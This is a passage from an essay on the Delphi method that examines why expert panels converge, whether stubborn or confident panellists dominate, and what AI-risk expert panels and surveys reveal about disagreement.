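Reconsidering narrows the spread of answers if panellists answer more carefully the second time, for example because they now understand what "faithful" means in the questionnaire. Ordinary inconsistency alone doesn't narrow it, for the reason given above, but it can be large, as Lange and colleagues' repeat survey of patients showed. Scheibe and colleagues found that about 15% of the panellists who had already given the most common rating changed it between rounds, and they treated movement of this size as noise.

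Majority pressure, unlike learning, should operate even when panellists see no reasons, as in the false-feedback experiments.

Dropout can be much heavier than in the worked example with Kendall's W, where one panellist left. In OBrien's review, one study lost about 80% of its participants and two others had return rates of about 30%.

#### Designs that tell them apart

The table lists a comparison that would reveal each cause.

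| Cause | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Second thoughts | First and second ratings by people who see no feedback |
| Learning from reasons | People who see only reasons and people who see no feedback |
| Majority pressure | People who see only ratings and people who see no feedback |
| Dropout | First-round ratings of everyone and of those who finished |

The first three comparisons fit into one experiment with four randomly assigned groups, which see no feedback, only reasons, only ratings, or both. Suppose the standard deviation starts at 2.0 in every group and nobody drops out. In the second round, it is 1.8 with no feedback, 1.6 with reasons, 1.2 with ratings and 1.1 with both. Reconsidering without feedback therefore reduces it by 0.2. Seeing reasons reduces it by a further 0.2, and seeing ratings by a further 0.6. Seeing both reduces it by a further 0.7, slightly less than the sum of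 the separate effects. In a standard Delphi with ratings and reasons, the spread would fall by almost half, and most of the fall would come from showing the ratings.

The effect of ratings alone would still combine majority pressure with anchoring and reasonable deference to colleagues. Adding a group that sees false ratings would show more directly how much a displayed answer moves panellists, but the researchers would have to deceive experts, tell them afterwards and exclude their ratings from the final list.

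The facilitator also can't easily show panellists' reasons without revealing the majority view. If panellists read 15 comments in favour of a principle and two against it, they can guess the distribution of ratings. To hide this, the facilitator would have to show the same number of arguments on each side, which would make a rare objection look more popular than it is.

The main practical obstacle is the number of panellists needed. For ratings with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the standard error of a standard deviation s from n people is about s / √(2(n − 1)). With 20 people and a standard deviation of 1.8, it is 0.3, which is larger than the effect of reasons in the example. Each group would need about 290 people to reduce the standard error of the difference between two groups to 0.1. Measuring how the same people change and averaging over many principles would lower that number,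 but researchers would still learn almost nothing from a typical panel of 20 experts split into four groups of five.

With a small panel, the facilitator can still compare first-round ratings with and without the dropouts, since this needs no extra participants. The facilitator can also check whether the agreement lasts. OBrien cites two studies in which convergence tended to decay with the time between rounds. We would expect this if some panellists had been following a figure they had just seen, though they may also have forgotten good arguments. To find out which, the facilitator could ask panellists some weeks after the last round to rate the principles again without feedback, and to write down the best argument they remember against their own rating. Someone who had learned from the exchange should usually be able to give one.

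## Can confident panellists dominate when nobody knows who they are?

Anonymity hides a panellist's name and rank, but not how long their comments are or how certain they sound. It also doesn't make anyone less stubborn. A panellist who hardly changes their answer between rounds keeps drawing more flexible colleagues towards it, even if those colleagues see only an average. In theory, this can give one person more than half of the influence in a panel of five. In real panels, though, whether people change their answers seems to depend more on how far they are from the majority than on how confident or experienced they are.

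### A model of one stubborn panellist

In a simple mathematical model, stubbornness alone can give a panellist extra weight. The model assumes fixed rules that real panellists may not follow. In each round, the facilitator shows everyone the mean rating, and panellist i moves a fixed fraction aᵢ of the way toward it. A panellist with aᵢ = 0.1 is stubborn, while one with aᵢ = 0.5 moves halfway to the mean.

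If xᵢ is the panellist's rating and m is the mean, the move is aᵢ(m − xᵢ). Dividing each move by aᵢ leaves m − xᵢ, and these distances add up to zero across the panel because the ratings above the mean balance those below it. The sum of all the values xᵢ/aᵢ therefore never changes. If the rounds went on indefinitely, everyone would end at the same rating c. Since the sum must still be what it was at the start,

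c = (Σ xᵢ/aᵢ) / (Σ 1/aᵢ).

The panel thus ends at an average of its starting ratings, with each panellist's rating weighted by 1/aᵢ. The weights are equal if everyone is equally stubborn, so panellists can dominate only by being more stubborn than others.

Suppose five panellists rate a principle on a nine-point scale. One starts at 9 and moves 10% of the way toward the panel's mean in each round, while the other four start at 5 and move 50%. The stubborn panellist has a weight of 10 and the others have 2 each, which gives the stubborn panellist 56% of the total weight, and the panel ends at (10 × 9 + 8 × 5) / 18 = 7.22. The table shows how the ratings change, and what happens if the facilitator shows the panel its median instead.

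| Round | Mean shown: stubborn panellist | Mean shown: each of the others | Mean shown: group mean | Median shown: stubborn panellist | Median shown: each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 5.8 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 8.68 | 5.4 | 6.06 | 8.6 | 5 |
| 3 | 8.42 | 5.73 | 6.27 | 8.24 | 5 |
| Eventually | 7.22 | 7.22 | 7.22 | 5 | 5 |

If panellists see the median, the four who start at 5 already match it and stay there, while the fifth slowly moves down to join them. This protects the panel from one stubborn member, but it also means that a lone dissenter loses, however good their reasons. Showing the median instead of the mean therefore replaces dominance by one panellist with pressure from the majority. Reporting the median at the end doesn't help if panellists saw the mean in earlier rounds. In the example, seeing the mean also raises the median, from 5 to 5.73 by the third round.

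The model belongs to a family that DeGroot described in 1974. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) explains the general version, in which people repeatedly replace their estimate with a weighted average of their own and their colleagues' estimates. Under broad conditions, the group converges on an average of its starting estimates, weighted by each member's influence. People can become influential because others pay attention to them or, as in the example, because they pay little attention to others.

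Real panels stop long before the ratings settle. By the third round, the mean has moved only about a third of the way from 5.8 to 7.22, so ending a study after two or three rounds limits how far a stubborn panellist can shift the mean.

### When stubbornness makes the group more accurate

On factual questions, a stubborn panellist sometimes knows enough to justify the extra influence. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) cites experiments and simulations by Becker, Brackbill and Centola, who found that a group's mean becomes more accurate if its more accurate members are also more stubborn. Dalkey's theory of holdouts and swingers relies on the same condition.

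Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, used a DeGroot model to separate two effects. They call the link between influence and accuracy "calibration", and the link between influence and holding an average opinion "herding". The group's mean moves toward the truth if calibration is stronger, and away from it if herding is stronger. Even calibration can go too far, because the most accurate member may still be less accurate than the group's average. A group that follows this person may overshoot the truth and end up further from it than before.

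They also derived a relationship between the accuracy of the group and that of its members. If error means the squared distance from the truth, then

change in average individual error = change in the group mean's error + change in variance.

Suppose the five ratings in the example were estimates of a quantity whose true value is 6. The group's answer, the mean, starts 0.2 away from the truth and ends 1.22 away, so its squared error rises from 0.04 to 1.49. Yet the individual panellists become more accurate on average. Their mean squared error falls from 2.6 to 1.49 because the variance of their ratings drops from 2.56 to zero.

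Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed six earlier experiments with 2,236 trials (each one group answering one question) and found that answers became more similar in 90% of trials. Individual accuracy therefore usually fared better than group accuracy. This is awkward for a Delphi study, because panellists can be right to think they learned something even when the facilitator's published figure has become less accurate.

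When panellists rate importance, nobody can check whether the one who started at 9 deserved 56% of the weight. The others can judge that panellist's knowledge only from indirect signs, such as how confident the panellist seems.

### Confidence and reputation are weak signs of knowledge

In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) found that people's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only at its highest level. They asked 52 people 32 general-knowledge questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 6. The correlation between confidence and error was only −0.03. Answers given with a confidence of 6 were good or very good 80% of the time, but 39% of those given with a 5 and 53% of those given with a 4 were bad or very bad.

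People still responded to confidence. In a second experiment, 59 participants answered 15 questions, saw another participant's estimate and confidence, and could then revise their own answer. They kept it in 53% of cases, compromised in 43% and adopted the other person's answer in 4%. Most kept their answer if they were more confident than the other person. Participants were influenced most by estimates moderately different from their own and tended to discount those very far away. After the exchange, high confidence was an even poorer guide to accuracy.

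Moussaïd and colleagues then simulated what would happen if 52 such people met in random pairs 300 times. Opinions gathered around either a highly confident person or a cluster of less confident people who agreed with one another. Highly confident people had to make up about 15% of the group to withstand a large majority, which would be three members of a panel of 20. The figure doesn't transfer directly to the Delphi method, because panellists see a summary of the whole group and often don't see anyone's confidence.

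Reputation predicts accuracy little better than confidence does. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports on six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. The experts introduced themselves briefly, then privately rated how well they and each of the others would do on factual questions from their field. Their ratings of themselves closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, with a correlation of 0.85, even though in some workshops most of them had only just met.

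But these ratings did not significantly predict accuracy in any workshop, either before or after discussion. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 participants, so a modest relationship could easily have been missed. In the final round, the better-regarded experts were slightly more accurate in five of the six workshops. The average correlation between regard and accuracy, weighted by workshop size, was about 0.18, which would explain only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. The average of the group's final answers did about as well as the best-regarded expert, or better, in every workshop but one.

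In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright (2011) also argue, drawing on social psychology, that a panellist's confidence may signal status rather than expertise, so anonymous panels may still face some of the social pressure that the Delphi method is meant to remove. This is most plausible if the facilitator reports how confident panellists are, or if panellists' comments reveal it.

However, there is some evidence that colleagues who have worked together for some time can tell who is good at a task. *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* describes an experiment in which established work groups forecast sales using four methods. The two largest improvements came from choosing the member whose forecast the group judged most accurate and from the first round of a Delphi. The experts in Burgman's workshops often had only a one-minute introduction to go on, and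 an anonymous panellist's tone is even weaker evidence of skill.

### Who changes their answer?

Confident panellists could dominate without anyone else noticing if they move their estimates less than others do. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) proposed a model of this kind in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*. They asked participants how many members of their group would do worse than them on a question, and assumed that people weight their own estimate by this number as a share of the group and give the remaining weight to the group's median. In a group of ten, someone who expects to do better than nine others would move 10% of the way toward the median, and someone who expects to do better than five would move 50%. These are the same fractions as in the earlier example, so a mistaken belief about one's own rank could be enough to make someone stubborn.

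Studies have given conflicting results on whether confident people change their answers less. *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts* (Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues, 2011) found evidence that they do in forecasts of Australian rules football. Forecasters who were less confident than the others were more likely to change their minds, and those who changed tended to move toward the majority.

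A later, more tightly controlled experiment by Bolger and colleagues (2023) found no such effect. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about coming events, then showed them between 6 and 18 answers with reasons. The researchers had prepared these from an earlier survey so that opposing answers always outnumbered supporting ones by two to one. Participants changed at most a little over one answer in ten. Their initial confidence, which averaged 77%, made no difference to whether they changed their answers, but those who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking changed more often.

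If this also holds for Delphi panels, it is a problem for anyone who averages ratings over several rounds, because in the model the panellists who are readiest to reconsider have the least influence on the final result. The changes in the experiment didn't improve accuracy overall, since about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

Expertise may predict who keeps their forecast better than confidence does. According to a later review by Barrios and colleagues, Rowe and Wright (1996) reported in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques* that the more expert panellists in a group were less inclined to change their forecasts. Gürçay and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that confidence and accuracy are only weakly connected. So the panellists who don't change their forecasts may include both those who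 know more and those who merely feel sure, and the others can't easily tell them apart.

#### Minority position matters more than experience

The largest body of data comes from real panels. *Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) analysed five Delphi studies in which 628 mental health professionals decided which of 160 to 184 aspects of functioning were relevant to patients with schizophrenia. Before giving their final answers, they saw their own previous answer and the percentage of the panel that had called each aspect relevant. Only 11.2% of more than 107,000 answers changed.

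Age, gender, profession, region and years of experience together explained at most about 7% of the variation in any type of change in panellists' answers. We can't tell from this analysis whether people who consider themselves experts change their answers less, because Barrios and colleagues removed self-rated expertise, which overlapped too much with the other variables.

Being in the minority made a much bigger difference. Judging from the averages, when at least 75% of the panel had called an aspect relevant, about 46% of the dissenting answers changed to agree with the majority, while only about 4% of the agreeing answers changed to disagree. Regression to the mean probably explains some of this gap, but Barrios and colleagues report that Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005), in *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*, also found that panellists who changed their answers tended to move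 toward the majority.

When fewer than 75% of the panel had called an aspect relevant, support for it tended to fall in the next round, even if a majority had backed it. The researchers had asked panellists to keep the final list short, which may have encouraged them to drop anything without clear support. The two-to-one majorities in the 2023 experiment were also below 75%, and Bolger and colleagues suspect that larger majorities might have changed more minds.

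These results make it less likely that a single confident panellist could dominate a large anonymous panel that sees only percentages, because the panellist would have to sway people who can see that most of their colleagues hold a different view. The risk is greater when opinion on a principle is evenly divided, or when a small panel sees a mean.

### Do meetings give individuals more influence?

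If anonymity prevents dominance, groups that meet should behave differently from groups that exchange answers by post. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) compared the two in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*. They had 346 general practitioners and mental health specialists rate treatments for conditions such as chronic back pain from 1 to 9 in 64 clinical scenarios. Sixteen groups then discussed the ratings at a facilitated meeting, while four much larger groups only received a summary by post. Everyone then rated the treatments again in private.

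Distance from the group was again the best predictor of a change. Clinicians moved about 0.3 points back toward their group's median for every point they were above or below it. Those with more extreme views moved a smaller fraction of the distance, although relatively few participants accounted for this. In the model, such people would carry more weight if the facilitator showed a mean, because they move the smallest fraction of the way toward it.

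The format made little difference to the ratings, which shifted in favour of treatment by 0.15 points less in the postal groups than in the groups that met. The average shift also varied little between groups, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 points, compared with 0.30 between participants. If forceful speakers had regularly pushed whole groups for or against treatment, we would expect larger differences between groups. But a speaker who argued for one treatment and against another could have strongly influenced the ratings without changing the group's average.

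Despite their professional knowledge, the mental health specialists didn't bring the general practitioners round to their view either. After adjustment for distance from the median, the specialists lowered their ratings of one form of psychotherapy by 0.21 points, while the general practitioners' average stayed the same. Carpenter and colleagues examined age, sex and profession but not confidence or speaking time, so their study is at best indirect evidence on dominance. The groups that met also gave their second ratings privately, which may have protected them from dominant members.

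In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, Graefe found a similarly small difference in accuracy. In experiments with 227 people and ten factual questions, Delphi groups did as well as meetings on eight questions and better on two, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. The task didn't require participants to combine different pieces of knowledge, so a dominant speaker had less chance to keep useful information out of the discussion.

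### Influence through written reasons

Written rationales bring some unequal influence back into an anonymous study. Every panellist's numerical answers take up the same space, but someone who writes three paragraphs about each principle will probably take up more of the facilitator's summary than someone who writes one sentence. Pilgrim and Becker note that discussion makes influence less equal even in groups where everyone can reach the same number of people, because some members are more talkative or persuasive.

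Bolger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were much more likely to accept advice that came with reasons, and written reasons had more effect than reasons given face to face. In panels, however, giving reasons doesn't necessarily make people change their answers more. According to Barrios and colleagues, Rowe and Wright's 1996 study found that panellists who received arguments changed their forecasts less than those who received statistics. Reading the arguments may let panellists judge whether the majority has a good case, instead of having to guess from a number, or it may help them think of replies. Bolger and Wright hope for the first effect, and recommend that facilitators collect detailed reasoning and feed it back so that panellists have a better guide to the truth than confidence or popularity.

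Some evidence suggests that sharing arguments, estimates and confidence can improve answers to factual questions. Gürçay and colleagues had students answer 16 questions, such as the height of the tallest building. Groups of 8 to 10 then discussed each question for 90 seconds in a written chat that also showed everyone's estimates and confidence. Their second answers were significantly more accurate on 75% of the questions, while students who reconsidered alone didn't improve on any. But we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the arguments rather than the displayed numbers.

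Gürçay and colleagues review two earlier experiments that provide limited evidence on this question. Rowe, Wright and McColl found that both statistics and arguments improved accuracy compared with no feedback. Best (1974) found that a Delphi group given both was more accurate than one given only statistics. But RAND's students gained nothing from exchanging reasons, so the benefit probably depends on whether panellists have anything useful to tell one another.

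Persuasive arguments can also lead people away from the truth. In the 2023 experiment, changes for the worse clearly outnumbered changes for the better on one of the ten questions. Bolger and colleagues concluded that more persuasive arguments don't necessarily lead to more accurate forecasts, particularly when an event could go either way regardless of which side has the best arguments.

The experiment also tested whether the number and variety of comments matter. Some participants saw slightly different versions of the same argument, while others saw three different arguments on each side. Variety had no overall effect on how often people changed their answers. Participants changed fewer answers when they saw nine comments than when they saw six, but changed more again as the number rose to 18. Bolger and colleagues speculate that people weigh the arguments when there are few, become overloaded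 when there are more, and eventually just count which side has the majority. If so, long summaries may strengthen majority pressure instead of drawing attention to good arguments.

This experiment did not isolate the effects of length and tone. Bolger and colleagues suggest counting the words in panellists' reasons and rating how persuasive they are, to see whether either predicts changes of opinion. A study ranking reasoning principles could test tone by giving some panellists a confident version of a comment and others a cautious version with the same argument. If the confident version changed ratings more, the difference would be due to tone alone. Comments can also undermine anonymity, since in a small field a distinctive argument may reveal who wrote it.

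## What happens when the panel consists of AI risk researchers?

The closest thing to a Delphi study of AI safety researchers appears to be *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, 272 experts judged 24 risks, from fraud and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals. The panel included experts from outside AI safety research, and it rated risks instead of principles. The study is still informative because the panellists work on AI and because some of the questions they were asked, such as who is responsible for preventing a harm, have no answer anyone could look up.

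### Who was on the panel

Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions on AI risk or governance. Of the 227 who stated their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations. Only nine (4%) worked at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. Of the 211 who gave their region, 79% came from Europe or North America. The panel also included risk specialists from financial firms, national policymakers, and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

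Panellists chose which risks they knew enough about to rate. The most popular choice was models' lack of transparency or interpretability, the risk closest to the subject of reasoning principles. 163 panellists (60%) claimed expertise in it, and only 34 did in environmental harm. Different, though overlapping, groups therefore rated different risks, and a risk can rank high because its own specialists are especially worried about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that panellists may have been more concerned than usual about the risks they work on. A study of reasoning principles would have the same problem if only interpretability researchers rated faithfulness.

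### What panellists saw between rounds

In the second and third rounds, panellists saw histograms of the group's ratings and could read one another's full, anonymous comments. The comments appeared below a summary, which a language model had written in at least one case.

Saeri and colleagues also filled in each panellist's earlier ratings on the questionnaire to save time. The average panellist claimed expertise in about eight risks. Each risk had two questions about severity, 14 ratings of how vulnerable and how responsible seven groups are, and 14 ratings of industries. Someone who answered everything would have given about 250 answers.

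Pre-filling a panellist's previous rating makes keeping it the easiest option. If a rating is the same in September and November, the panellist may have read the comments and decided to keep it, or may have clicked past it. Pre-filling should slow convergence, while displaying the group's answer should speed it up, so each effect can make the other hard to detect.

We don't know how far this panel converged. The paper and its supplement have no table of how ratings changed between rounds. MIT's *Delphi findings*, a set of interactive charts, breaks the answers down by severity, scenario and type of risk, but apparently not by round. The researchers have made their data public, so others could calculate the changes and check whether the 58 panellists who dropped out had given different first-round ratings from the 214 who finished. This 21% loss is close to the 19% average that Schifano and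 Niederberger found for shrinking panels.

#### Reasons for moving and for holding out

The panellists' comments give some idea of how they used the feedback. One agreed with others' comments and raised their rating of schools' vulnerability to failures among interacting AI systems from minimal to high, citing how many AI tools students and teachers now use. Another saw the group's low ratings for overreliance on AI, decided the group was underestimating the problem, and raised several of their own ratings in response, moving further from the group.

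Others refused to change their ratings. One defended the view that false information makes every group at least highly vulnerable, writing, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating." Another continued to rate governments and regulators as "minimally responsible" for AI-assisted fraud, arguing that calling them responsible would be like blaming judges for crimes.

The argument about judges seems to be partly about the word "responsible". Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. Regulators may have an obligation to deal with fraud without having caused it. So two panellists who agree on all the facts can give different ratings by stressing different parts of the definition. The same could happen with a reasoning principle that combines several qualities.

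We can't tell from these comments how common each reaction was. The researchers picked them for being representative, clear, concrete and different from one another, and a panellist who moved toward the median had no need to write anything.

### Agreement at the ends of the scale

Panellists rated how vulnerable each of the seven groups is to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The study's test for consensus was met by 81% of the combinations of group and risk with a median rating of 5, but only 14% of those with a median of 3 (moderately vulnerable).

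Experts may find extreme cases easier to judge, but part of the pattern comes from how medians work. A median can only be 5 if more than half of the panel answered 5. A median of 3 can mean that most panellists consider a group moderately vulnerable, or that only a few do and the rest split about evenly between 1 and 5. A middling median for a reasoning principle would be just as ambiguous.

The consensus rule also matters, and Saeri and colleagues describe theirs in three ways. According to the methods section, at least 90% of ratings must be within one point of the median and more than 60% must be equal to it. The supplement gives the second threshold as 50%, and the figure captions mention only the 90% condition. The table applies each version to two invented sets of ratings from 100 panellists.

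| Number of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s | Median | Rule in the captions | Rule in the supplement | Rule in the methods section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 8, 37, 55 | 5 | Consensus | Consensus | No consensus |
| 2, 26, 44, 25, 3 | 3 | Consensus | No consensus | No consensus |

A median of 5 always satisfies the supplement's 50% condition, while a median of 3 often doesn't. It is unclear which version of the rule produced the figures of 81% and 14%, though the difference between the versions may just be an editing mistake. If the researchers required a minimum share of ratings to equal the median, the rule contributed to the gap. If they used only the 90% condition, the gap is more impressive, because "within one point" covers three of the five possible ratings when the median is 3 but only two when it is 5.

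### A ranking without a clear leader

Panellists judged severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030. Saeri and colleagues applied no consensus rule here and reported averages, because they didn't want to reduce each panellist's uncertainty to a single number.

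The five risks rated most severe had nearly equal mean scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks each averaged 3.49, followed by centralisation of power at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. Ranking by the chance of causing a catastrophe would separate two of the tied risks, since the panel gave weapons and cyberattacks 21.0% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) and competition 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%). But these intervals overlap considerably, so the list of the five most severe risks is more informative than their order.

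A simpler question, which asked all panellists to choose the risks that worried them most, up to three out of 24, produced a different list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% of panellists chose them, followed by centralisation of power (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation (22.1%). The panel did have preferences, since each risk would have received about 12.5% if everyone had picked three at random.

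Overreliance on AI ranked 8th among these concerns and 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks outside panellists' own expertise may come to mind easily, or that panellists care about harms the severity scale doesn't capture. Also, anyone on the panel could name overreliance as a concern, but only those who claimed expertise in it rated its severity. Ranking reasoning principles by average rating could likewise produce a different list from asking panellists to choose their top three.

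Panellists rated the danger that people might mistreat AI systems capable of suffering, but the severity scale covered only harm to people, institutions and the environment. The instructions told them to adapt the column on human rights. Their comments showed that they had interpreted the question in different ways, which the ratings alone would not have revealed. The researchers therefore left this risk out of the main charts and warned readers not to conclude from its low ratings that it is unimportant.

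### Disagreements that facts can't settle

Saeri and colleagues separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. How exposed a group is to a risk is largely a factual question, which better evidence could in principle settle. More data won't settle whether to hold the suppliers of computing power responsible when several AI systems interact badly, because the answer depends on how much weight one gives to distant causes. The researchers call this second kind of disagreement "largely normative", meaning that it concerns what people ought to do.

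Panellists also disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedent. The researchers conclude that a Delphi study reveals such disagreements but doesn't resolve them. They suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides work together to find out why they disagree.

Reasoning principles could divide a panel in the same way. A panellist who wants models to be useful to doctors and one who wants auditors to be able to detect deception may rank the principles differently, no matter how many rounds they complete.

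### Months of argument with little movement

Earlier attempts to bring opponents together on AI risk have not produced much agreement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 forecasters spent four months predicting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. The two groups had large disagreements, and discussion did little to reduce them.

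*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks in spring 2023, they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or an extremely long-lasting collapse.

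| Median forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

At the end, the concerned participants' median forecast was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Forecasts had changed only slightly, and the discussion did not cause all of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

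Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. The researchers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find dangerous capabilities in AI systems, but the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about 5%.

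Rosenberg and colleagues found deeper differences in how the two groups reasoned. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they doubted that long theoretical arguments are much use in forecasting. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight. The groups therefore disagreed about what good reasoning looks like, which a panel on reasoning principles would have to judge. Both groups could rate "the response is logically valid" highly and still disagree about whether a model should trust a ten-step argument that it has no data to check.

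#### Would the same people resist a majority?

This project does not show that people who argue about AI risk are immune to majority pressure. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so large changes were unlikely from the start. In ordinary Delphi panels, being in the minority is one of the best predictors of a changed answer, but this project had no majority to follow because there were 11 people on each side. Unlike Delphi panellists, the participants also met in video calls.

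Colleagues' opinions seem to matter in this field. For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence, but they don't rule out that participants would simply defer to their social circle. A Delphi median is ambiguous in the same way, since it could reflect either evidence or deference.

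### How AI experts divide

Who is on the panel may matter more than the feedback. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that its users can control, while those in the other expect advanced AI to behave more like an independent agent, with drives such as self-preservation. The table shows average agreement with some of the survey's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at science and engineering than the best human scientists.

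| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
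| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The groups were close on the last statement and far apart on the first. Suppose a facilitator shows a panel of 20 its mean rating for the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated. If the panellists answer like those in the survey, the mean would be 2.07 with 15 safety researchers and five people from industry, and 3.07 with those numbers reversed. The facilitator can therefore move the displayed mean by a full point through the choice of panellists, before anyone has responded to feedback. If panellists then drift toward the mean, the first panel will appear to agree that the risks are real, and the second will settle near neutral.

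Field's figures for safety researchers are rough. Safety researchers made up only 9.3% of respondents, probably just seven people, since their averages are all multiples of one-seventh. Most of them had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge. Only about 10% of those invited completed the survey. Some opinions, especially about how far away AGI is, may have changed since the survey because AI has advanced so quickly.

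Better information may do little to bring the groups together. Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. People who knew the concept better were less likely to consider catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. But the correlation was only −0.23, which would explain about 5% of the variation, and people who consider the risks exaggerated may also have less reason to read about them. The sceptics who worked with Rosenberg and colleagues are stronger evidence against this explanation, because they learned the arguments well and hardly changed their views.

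Field also had respondents read one of four short texts, ranging from a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell to a news article that didn't mention AGI. Their opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had an effect. Feedback in a Delphi study summarizes what one's colleagues think, which is different from a single article, so we can learn little about it from this result.

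### What may be different about this field

The false-feedback experiments tested students, Air Force officers and people with a background in mathematics, not AI safety researchers. These researchers might behave differently, but the reasons for thinking so are still hypotheses.

#### Shared reading and public positions

People who have read the same papers may agree before the first round. If seven safety researchers answered Field's question about turning off AIs, their average of 1.29 means that at least five chose "strongly disagree". Such early agreement would normally support the panel's judgement, but if the panellists formed their views from the same few sources, seven matching answers are weaker evidence than seven independent ones. Answers that start close together would also have little room to converge, and the facilitator might wrongly conclude that the panel had resisted group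 pressure.

The larger study offers some evidence against this, because its panellists' top concerns covered many different risks. But that panel was also much more varied. Shared reading is probably a greater danger in a small panel recruited from one research community.

Public positions should have the opposite effect and make panellists slower to change their views. At least 85% of the panellists in the study by Saeri and colleagues had made three or more substantial contributions to the subject. Panellists who respond anonymously still have published views, and those who expect to go on defending them have a reason not to change them. The adversarial collaboration only weakly supports this idea, because most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters, who presumably had less of a reputation at stake on AI, and they hardly changed their views either.

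#### Recognisable arguments

A favourite example or turn of phrase can reveal who a panellist is, as can a distinctive argument. Some comments in the risk study contained clues about the writer's work. One panellist commenting on the welfare of AI systems mentioned having published on the topic, and only 48 panellists had claimed expertise in it. Others mentioned running an AI startup or experience with deploying AI products.

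Readers may be able to tell that several comments come from the same person, even if they can't name that person. Comments on discrimination, false information, cyberattacks and fraud all compare losses with a limit of $20 billion a year. The study's threshold for a catastrophe was $100 billion over five years, so one panellist probably divided it by five and used the result in each comment. These comments are also long and forceful. A reader who linked them would get to know a confident colleague with views on many subjects, which is close to what anonymity is supposed to prevent.

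Nobody has shown that panellists in this study recognised one another or gave extra weight to those they recognised. The panel had 272 people in 37 countries, so most of them probably didn't know most of the others. Recognition would be much more likely in a panel of 20 researchers who work on reasoning traces, review each other's papers and attend the same conferences. The facilitator could test for it by asking panellists after the last round to guess who wrote a few of the comments.

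#### Panellists as authors

The risk study has 188 authors, including a core research team of five and many of the panellists. The paper also thanks 54 more experts by name and says that some chose to remain anonymous. Readers therefore know who much of the panel was, but not who gave which rating or wrote which comment.

Naming panellists gives them credit for a good deal of work and lets readers judge whether the panel was competent. But panellists who know beforehand that they will be named may avoid ratings that would make the group's result look odd, or they may take more care. They should also be more motivated to finish, but the dropout rate was about average, so any effect on completion was probably small.

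A long author list can also make agreement look stronger than it was. Several comments reject the group's medians outright, but readers may assume that all 188 authors endorse them. One panellist, who may be among the authors, wrote that the consensus view on responsibility for security vulnerabilities "doesn't reflect reality". Another, who may also be an author, thought that the group misunderstood what developers of general-purpose models can do about polluted information.

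#### Pressure from employers

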